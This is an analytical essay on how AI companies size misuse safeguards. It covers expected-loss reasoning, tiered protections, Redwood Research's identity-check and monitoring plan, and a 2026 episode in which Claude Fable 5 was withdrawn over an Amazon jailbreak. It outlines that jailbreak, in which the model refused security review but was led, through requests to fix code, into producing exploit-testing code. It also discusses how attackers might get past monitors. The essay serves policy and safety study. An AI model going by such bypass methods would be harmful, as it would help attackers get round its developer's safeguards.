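An argument from rare disasters can justify almost any precaution. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth unless people spend $10 trillion to deflect it. If losing everything counts as infinitely bad, people should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^20, or far less. Real societies don't behave like this, and they would starve if they did. By the same reasoning, someone could insist that a supermarket guard against its recipe assistant causing a global catastrophe, however unlikely that is.

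A company can avoid overspending on very unlikely disasters by putting a finite figure on the loss and requiring a reason for the probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds only $10 to the expected loss. To justify an expensive safeguard, someone has to explain how a jailbreak of the product could lead to the disaster and why the chance is much higher than one in a trillion.

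Safeguards can also cause rare disasters. If a classifier blocks a virologist's questions during an outbreak, people could die because of the delay. This is no more far-fetched than many misuse scenarios, so a company that considers rare, severe harms from misuse should also consider those from its safeguards.

Many products also can't do catastrophic harm, which a company can check by testing the model without its safeguards. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which people planned how to acquire a hypothetical bioweapon, to measure how much the AI helped beyond what people can get from the internet. If such a trial shows no capability gain, a jailbreak adds nothing to the risk of a bioweapon. The model's developer is better placed to run these trials than a company, such as a supermarket, that rents it.

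Attackers may also go elsewhere. One company's safeguards achieve nothing if every attacker it turns away gets the same help from another. Nordhaus points out that a catastrophe, however terrible, has no bearing on a policy that can't prevent it. This objection is serious in computer security, where two of the four models in FAR.AI's test were easy to jailbreak. It is weaker in biology, where attackers have fewer alternatives because all four models withstood the test.

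### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the rare disasters seriously but doubts that companies should put much effort into jailbreak resistance. In 2025 Greenblatt opposed a proposal that Anthropic remove a feature that developers liked but that made jailbreaks easier. Greenblatt argued that AI companies generally shouldn't put jailbreak resistance ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems, and didn't think removing this feature would be useful practice.

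Greenblatt tentatively thought that the world might benefit if companies offered the public a version of their models without refusals, alongside the guarded one. The main worry was that people might come to expect such versions, and companies might then keep releasing them when the models had become far more dangerous.

But Greenblatt was also sympathetic to a stricter standard, under which a company's activities should clearly do more good than harm, enough that the company could, for example, buy insurance for them. That standard would probably require jailbreak resistance once models became somewhat better at helping people make bioweapons. Greenblatt thought strong safeguards, combined with access for researchers without those safeguards, probably already passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

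The two positions are consistent because Greenblatt doesn't believe the companies plan to follow the insurance standard when AI threatens human survival, since that would mean more or less shutting down. It then seems less important to hold them to the standard for smaller harms, even ones of perhaps $30 billion a year, particularly if doing so takes effort away from reducing the larger danger.

This last step is open to question, because jailbreak resistance competes with other safety work only if it uses the same people and money. Running a classifier now takes little money from other work, but the specialists who build classifiers are scarce. Greenblatt's concern is therefore reasonable for work that needs many specialists, but much less so for safeguards that a company has already built.

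Those who wanted the feature removed also had an argument from precedent. If all the large companies agreed to remove it, none would lose customers to the others. But the longer one held out, the more likely it was that everyone would give up. The same could be true of safeguards in general. Customers used to a weakly guarded product will resent stricter rules, and a company is more likely to give in to those customers if its competitors have.

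Good evidence supports the case for practice. Anthropic needed more than a year to go from a commercially unusable prototype classifier to one that rarely refuses ordinary requests. A company that waited until its model was dangerous would have had to launch with either the prototype or no classifier. Greenblatt's earlier Redwood Research essay, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, discusses how a company could prevent catastrophes even if its models can still be jailbroken. Monitoring and identity checks are ways to do that, and they also require practice.

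### When proportional protection is safe

A company can safely set its protection by expected loss if the possible harm meets four conditions:

- **It is bounded.** The company knows roughly the worst that could happen, including the case where one jailbreak works for everyone at once.
- **It is observable.** Failures show up in testing or soon after release, while they are still small.
- **It is reversible.** Someone can repair the damage or stop it from growing.
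- **It falls on people who can be compensated.** The victims are alive and identifiable, money would make up for their loss, and the company has enough of it.

| Product | Bounded | Observable | Reversible | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant on a weak model | Yes | Yes, screenshots spread quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Talking teddy bear | Partly, a flaw may reach many children | Partly, parents may not hear the conversation | Not if a child is badly hurt | Partly |
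| Generator that edits photographs of people | Partly, one method can produce thousands of victims | Partly, a victim may never find out | No, copies remain | Partly |
| General assistant that can help with pathogens | No | No | No | No |

A company can change some of these answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A toymaker that gives parents and researchers an easy way to report problems, and takes their reports seriously, can learn about more of its failures. An image company that keeps its pictures on its own platform can delete more of them.

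If a product fails one of the conditions, the company shouldn't rely on its expected-loss figure alone, because that figure probably leaves out part of the harm. The company also needs a minimum level of protection that it won't lower just because nothing has gone wrong so far. The recipe assistant needs no such minimum while it runs on a weak model, but the supermarket should recheck the four conditions whenever its supplier replaces the model with a stronger one.

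## Different levels of protection for different uses, models and users

Companies cannot estimate the stakes of every request separately, so they sort requests into tiers and protect some tiers much more heavily than others. A request's tier can depend on its subject, the model that answers it, the person who sends it and the product they are using.

### Tiers by subject

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has dedicated safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications pass a flagged cybersecurity request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology request to Opus 5. On most other subjects, Anthropic relies mainly on how it trained the model to respond.

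Each dedicated classifier costs money to build and adds false refusals, so developers build them first for the subjects where a jailbreak could do the most damage. This helps explain why AISI's experts can need hours to jailbreak a model on biology but only minutes on other harmful content.

A subject can move up a tier as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the company is extending its cyber safeguards to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. When models could only explain known ciphers, a jailbreak on this subject gave an attacker little more than a textbook would. It becomes far more useful to an attacker once a model might find a weakness that nobody has published.

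Developers choose these tiers with catastrophes in mind, so they may not suit a consumer product. Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5 in June that the model's cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult to break, but that the model had got worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Users of a companion app are far more likely to bring up suicide than to attack a power grid, so the app's maker has to do its own testing of how the model responds to that subject.

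### Tiers by model

The leading developers have published policies that link safeguards to a model's capability. Under these policies, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, tests new models for it, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that has it. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing in June 2025, as its models approached such a threshold in biology. It says it is applying the same principle to Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

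The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | What safeguards against misuse must achieve | What happens if rivals protect their models less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals and small teams must not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic keeps a fixed minimum for chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't promise to follow its wider recommendations alone |
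| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case must satisfy an internal review before general release | Google DeepMind's use of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

These standards are all qualitative. Anthropic comes closest to setting a standard for attacker effort. It wants developers to make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The word "sustainably" matters because spending ten hours on a single jailbreak is a minor delay for someone who will spend months on a weapon. It becomes a serious obstacle if the company keeps closing the jailbreak and the attacker needs a new one every week. Once a model could replace the rare specialists who can design new kinds of weapons,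 Anthropic recommends that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

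A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The complaint is fair because two honest reviewers could disagree about what "sufficiently" means, and neither could prove the other wrong. Anthropic admits that its own recommendations have a similar problem, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

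The critic also considers misuse fairly low-stakes for models people use over the internet, because small incidents will probably come before large ones and the company can then withdraw the model. This seems reasonable for most cyberattacks, but not for a pathogen.

### Whether rivals can lower the bar

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It then separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

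This argument is much stronger for pauses in development than for jailbreak safeguards. A company that stops training models falls behind its rivals, while one that spends an extra 1% on computing to run a classifier hardly does. Anthropic seems to accept the difference, because it kept its main safeguards against chemical and biological weapons among the measures it will take whatever its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these safeguards as classifiers, access controls and security controls.

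The classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. A minimum based on an old design becomes less useful as attackers improve, so the company has to keep finding new attacks before outsiders do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The comparison covered its biological weapons classifiers.

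OpenAI's position is more flexible. AI News reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It says it would also check that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

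OpenAI can easily meet the condition of staying more protective than a rival if the rival's safeguards are weak. If someone can jailbreak the rival's model for $58, a model that costs $100 to jailbreak is more protective. The condition on overall risk has a similar weakness, because one more poorly protected model adds little risk when attackers can already get the same help from a rival. OpenAI could therefore most easily justify lowering its requirements when the industry's protection was already poor.

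### Tiers by user

Like earlier versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on less powerful models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

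Access for biologists has been expanding. R&D World reported that when Anthropic released the previous version, Mythos 5.1, it offered life scientists access only by invitation, at selected US organisations, under a programme it had developed with the US government.

OpenAI's counterpart for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and then applying to Anthropic's scheme, and calls the two similar.

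Under these schemes, a company can relax its safeguards when it knows who is asking and why. When a known vaccine laboratory asks about a dangerous virus, the question is less likely to be malicious, and refusing to answer does more damage to useful work. The same question from an anonymous account might deserve a refusal.

But a company checks an organisation only once, and anyone who later obtains one of its logins has the same access. Anthropic says some of the attempted misuse it saw in 2026 involved logins stolen from business customers, and that stolen logins are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A thief with a Mythos login gets much of what a jailbreak of Fable would provide, without having to find one. If 500 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance per year of losing a login, thieves will get about five logins a year. The accounts with the weakest safeguards therefore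 need the closest monitoring.

### Tiers by product

A deployer that rents a model gets some of the developer's safeguards with it and has to supply the rest. The division varies between suppliers, but it often looks like this:

| Safeguard | Does it come with the model? | What the deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Test it with the product's own subjects and users |
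| Classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks | Often | Decide what users see after a block |
| Limits on subject | No | Restrict the product to its purpose and test the restriction |
| Limits on tools | No | Withhold tools that the product doesn't need, and have a person approve risky actions |
| Age limits | No | Decide whether children may use the product, and design for them if so |
| Monitoring and bans | Partly | Tell its own users apart and close the accounts of those who misuse the product |

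A company may have to do some work even for safeguards that come with the model. For example, companies that use Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves. If a company forgets, its users will presumably get a refusal instead.

Bans are a bigger problem. If a supermarket's recipe assistant sends every request through one account, the developer sees a single customer. The developer can cut off the supermarket, but it can't ban one shopper unless the supermarket labels each user's requests. The supermarket may not know who its users are either if it doesn't require them to log in.

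Age-based protections depend on the product. Nearly everyone who talks to a teddy bear is a child, so its maker can apply the strictest rules on sex, self-harm and dangerous objects to every conversation. A general chatbot has users of all ages, so its maker has to ask everyone for proof of age or guess their age from how they write. If the guess is wrong, the chatbot either refuses an adult harmless help or gives a child too little protection, so the maker has to decide which error to prefer on each subject.

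### Identity checks and bans in place of resistance

Redwood Research's plan for preventing catastrophic misuse of models that are still easy to jailbreak uses biological weapons as its main example. Under the plan, an AI company would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate model that knows the subject, at perhaps five times the price. Users of that model would have to prove who they are, for instance with a passport. Several different AI monitors would check their conversations, and experts would review the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught trying to make a weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak.

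The monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, and the monitors catch each harmful request with a probability of only 5% while sending 0.1% of all requests to human reviewers. The chance that they miss all 100 requests is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company has about a 99.4% chance of stopping the attacker before they finish.

This calculation assumes that each request has a separate chance of being caught. If one trick fooled the monitors every time, an attacker who had it could ask all 100 questions without being caught. Redwood Research recognises this danger but hopes that attackers will struggle to fool several different monitors at once, especially when a failed attempt can get them banned. The company would test this by having experts in biology and AI try to get about 50 varied weapons requests past the monitors.

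With 200 attackers, about one would succeed even if the safeguards were 99.4% reliable. Redwood Research proposes tracking how many attempts are discovered. If more than three FBI investigations were open at once, for example, the company would have to shut down the service or make it much more reliable.

Redwood Research thinks cybercrime allows more leeway because the main danger is that AI makes hacking cheaper. It might take more than 100,000 requests to do $100 million of damage, which is less than $1,000 per request. A company could tolerate some misuse, estimate the total damage, and require identity checks if it got too high. Today's strongest models weaken this argument because they can find serious flaws that a human hacker might miss, and a single flaw in widely used software can be worth far more than $1,000.

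In its framework, OpenAI also accepts monitoring and trusted access, not just robustness to jailbreaks, as possible grounds for arguing that safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

The approach works badly for an anonymous product with millions of users. Suppose a banned user can open a new account in five minutes and keep the answers they already have. An attacker who needs 100 answers will lose about five accounts and spend only about 25 minutes replacing them. The same monitors would almost certainly have stopped a user with a verified identity.

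Few people would show a passport for an everyday task such as finding a recipe, and a company that required one from everyone would have to protect a large collection of passport data. Asking for a phone number or bank card is less intrusive and still makes each new account harder to get. That may deter casual misusers, though a determined attacker can buy phone numbers.

Monitoring also does little against harms that take only one or two requests. If it caught 5% of requests, the company would miss 19 out of 20 people who each wanted a single fake nude. Identity checks might still deter people, since someone who would humiliate a classmate anonymously may hesitate to do it under their own name.

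Redwood Research notes that none of this works for open models, which attackers can run on their own computers. Monitoring is also harder if customers can train a model further, because they might teach it things the monitors can't recognise. Identity checks and bans can replace much of the jailbreak resistance in a specialised service for known users, but most consumer products need safeguards that work on the first request from a stranger.

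### A floor under the tiers

Tiers let a company spend less on protection where it expects less harm, but the company may be wrong about the harm or have reasons to underestimate it. A fixed minimum level of protection applies regardless of the company's estimate. Timm and colleagues propose one in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A frontier model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks in their set can reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

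Timm and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly how robust a model should be. They argue that a minimum is much easier to set, because several companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks, and a company that fails the test could have passed by copying those defences.

The main argument for a minimum level of protection across products is that attackers can choose whichever is cheapest to jailbreak. Suppose four equally capable products cost $50, $300, $14,000 and $14,000 to jailbreak. An attacker will pay $50. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking the two best-protected products would not change that, but bringing the other two up to their current level would raise the price to $14,000. Once some products are well protected, improving them further achieves much less than improving the others.

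A floor also needs a test that companies can afford to repeat. FAR.AI's results suggest that cheap automated attacks are good at finding weak points. The random attacks mostly succeeded against the same models in the same subjects as the expert's attacks did. Across ten combinations of model and subject, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI plans to consider adaptive attacks in later versions of the standard.

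FAR.AI wrote its standard for frontier models, but there is a reasonable case for applying the same minimum to small consumer products. An attacker doesn't care whether help with a weapon comes from a famous chatbot or a recipe assistant. If a supermarket's recipe assistant runs on a powerful model with weaker safeguards than the developer's own chatbot, it becomes a back door to that model. The supermarket could easily overlook this because it thinks of the product as a source of recipes. A fixed rule would guard against that mistake, and following it would cost the supermarket little if the safeguards came with the model.

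But a small product may run on a model that knows nothing useful about weapons. Making its owner test for resistance to nuclear weapons requests would cost money and prevent no harm. Such costs burden small companies most. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic similarly says that any system for deciding who must submit safety arguments should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The standard also covers the wrong subjects for many consumer products, such as talking toys.

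The floor should probably apply to models based on what they can do, rather than to products based on who sells them. The developer of a powerful model could then test it once for a hundred shops, provided each shop kept the developer's safeguards on. A shop that downloaded a powerful open model and removed its refusals would have to meet the floor itself. The floor would add little protection for abilities that anyone can already get from a free model, since attackers would just use that model.

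Products for children need their own minimum standard, covering different harms. A toymaker should make sure that plain questions, well-known tricks and an hour of persistent conversation don't produce sexual content or instructions for dangerous acts. This standard is much easier to meet than resistance to weeks of expert attack, but Kumma, the teddy bear that PIRG tested, would have failed it.

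### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Sometimes a company finishes a model before its safeguards are strong enough for release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches, but Fable 5.2 remained available.

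In June Anthropic dealt with imprecise classifiers by releasing Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its decision to wait this time may mean that blocking more requests would not have been enough. Broader blocking helps when a classifier detects a dangerous subject but can't distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, but not when a jailbreak hides the subject.

With the pause, Anthropic put safeguards ahead of a launch without waiting for its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such examples spread because responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which leads competitors to copy them. Johnson reports that the pause was meant to nudge other leading developers towards a larger halt.

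Anthropic still decides what standard its classifiers must reach and when they have reached it. It has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have, which should make a weak decision easier to spot. But these evaluators can't stop a competitor from releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards during the pause, and attackers could use that model instead.

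## The 2026 withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Five months before its voluntary pause in November, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users because the US government considered a jailbreak of the model dangerous. Anthropic considered it minor. Both agreed that the method worked but disagreed about what an attacker could do with it.

### Nineteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and gave the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Within two days, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else.

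Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An export control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees.

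Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, tested his access once a minute with a script and lost access at 9:59 that evening. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

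After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic suspended it.

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

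Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand a flaw and confirm that a repair works, but an attacker can use it as a starting point.

When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless.

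This comparison is good evidence about Amazon's examples but weaker evidence about the method. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether Fable 5 would have found harder ones. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* proposed an experiment that could. It would use valuable, unpatched real code with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the code through Fable 5 using Amazon's method, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the jailbreak would have given attackers nothing new. Anthropic's published account describes only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

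### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had got past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

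Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

The case for acting quickly was stronger than many critics allowed. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and a method may be able to do more than a demonstration shows. AISI's testers needed only about two days to extend their own jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to attacks with several steps, and officials couldn't yet know whether Amazon's method could be extended in the same way. According to CyberScoop, they also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Acting quickly also risked less lasting harm than waiting, because Anthropic could switch the model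 back on after a false alarm, but nobody could recover secrets that a foreign spy agency had stolen with it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspension costs $20 million a day and that without it the jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so it is worth suspending the model for up to five days to find out more. If tests then lower the estimated chance to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $10 million, the cost of half a day's suspension. The same reasoning therefore supports both a sudden shutdown and ending it soon after reassuring tests.

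Some officials believed the jailbreak was much worse than Anthropic said. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris and Anthropic both read Amazon's report, and neither describes such a workaround.

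Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor could not establish what led officials to suspect this. With that access, China might have copied the model by training another on its answers. This suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had little need for a jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address the suspicion. But Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

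The government's procedure is harder to defend than its initial caution. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, reports that four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluation and the criteria for restoring access on 18 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

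The government may also have approved the safeguards a few days earlier. A person close to Anthropic said officials had tested Fable 5 and agreed to its release, according to a version of the Reuters report carried by teiss. New evidence can justify reversing an approval, but a company can't plan for a reversal unless it knows what evidence would be enough.

### What the security experts said

Moussouris opposed the order even though she thought the jailbreak was easy. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, so a model that won't help with this work is less useful to them. She argued that no one could remove the behaviour described in Amazon's report without weakening the model for defence.

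Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. He said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). These experts use such models at work, so they have an interest in keeping them, but they are also best placed to judge how useful the models are to defenders.

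The security writer Bruce Schneier was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He wrote in a short post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails against cyberattacks and that the restriction "was bypassed within days". He did not say which jailbreak he meant. His readers discussed a different one, by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic had disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

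Schneier's point counts against anyone who took "strong safeguards" to mean that nothing would get through, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the model was. With a wide safety margin, attackers may well get some requests answered within days, but the first of these should do little harm.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says anything that still gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

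Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate on 12 June. But Anthropic, which benefits from this assessment, made it public without the test results that outsiders would need to check it.

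The 99% figure applies to one method, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles others. Blocking this method also does little to limit attackers, because they can get the same results from Kimi K2.7.

Honest users lost more. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Most of this work is benign by the company's own categories. Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other American developers will now feel pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive. Alberto worries in *Fable is Back* that this kind of work will stay capped at the level of Opus 4.8 however good newer models get.

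Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints probably had little to do with the new classifier, since Fable 5 already blocked almost all biology questions when Anthropic first launched it.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

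### A loss that depends on other people's judgement

No one has shown that Amazon's jailbreak helped anyone attack anything. It still took Anthropic's best product off the market for 19 days, a loss to both the company and its customers. A company that counts only the harm done with a jailbreak will underestimate its expected loss.

Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-50 chance each year that a regulator or a major partner will treat a minor jailbreak as a serious one and force a 19-day suspension that costs it $10 million a day. That adds $3.8 million a year to its expected loss. If it could resolve the dispute in two days, the figure would fall to $400,000. The company might therefore gain more from preparing its evidence than from slightly improving its classifier.

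Anthropic had evidence ready on the night of the order, when it said in a statement that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Officials were "unmoved by Amodei's arguments", according to Politico's account in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A company with a commercial interest in its product is not a credible judge of that product's safety, so it should agree with the government in advance on an outside tester whom both trust and who can repeat the comparison within a day or two.

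A company that takes this advice too far, out of fear of officials' reactions, may block whatever looks alarming in a demonstration, even if it is harmless, and neglect less dramatic misuse such as fraud. It may also tell the government less. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

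A small company whose chatbot ran only on Fable 5 would have lost it that Friday night, even though nobody had jailbroken the company's product. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a company that had already tested its chatbot on Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening.

### Demanding a model that nobody can jailbreak

The computer scientist Ben Goertzel understood the government to be asking for an "un-jailbreakable" Fable 5. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, he calls that idea "a rhetorical notion, not a technical one", because nobody can reduce the chance of every abuse to zero.

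Sacks described a narrower demand, that Anthropic fix one known jailbreak or withdraw the model. That demand is coherent, and a tester can check whether the company has met it. A general rule that a model must be withdrawn whenever someone finds a jailbreak would be impossible to meet, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). That would be true if regulators applied the rule consistently.

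A workable demand must specify which of the model's abilities to keep from attackers, who the attacker is and how much effort the attacker makes. For example, a regulator could require that a skilled team working for a month be unable to make Fable 5 reliably find flaws that no other public model can find, and that Anthropic take no more than a day to close any method that succeeds. A product can fail that test, and its maker can know beforehand what it must do to pass.

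The month might need to be a year for biology, where Goertzel notes that an attacker has to succeed only once. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. If Amazon's researchers had got past the biology safeguards instead, a sudden shutdown on incomplete evidence would have been much easier to justify.

### What a shared scale would have changed

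The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the dispute would not have made the two sides agree on how severe Amazon's jailbreak was. Anthropic found no capability gain, so it would presumably have rated the jailbreak CJS-0, the lowest band. An official who believed that the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos would have rated it at or near the top.

The scale might have helped Amodei and Sacks see what they disagreed about, because it separates breadth from capability gain. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Sacks replied that it was serious. Both could have been right, since a method that works on only one kind of task can still be dangerous if that task is finding unknown flaws in banking software. Their dispute was over capability gain, which an experiment like Zvi's could probably have measured in days.

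A rating also has to lead to a decision. By 18 June the White House and Anthropic were discussing a common way to rate jailbreaks that could help determine when the government should step in, according to Politico's report in Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026). Anthropic's draft defines the bands but doesn't specify which would justify withdrawing a model from the public. Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). Kessler also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

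Even an agreed rating of CJS-0 might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The scale covers jailbreaks, not stolen logins or copied models, so the rating would not have addressed the officials' suspicion that China already had access to Mythos.
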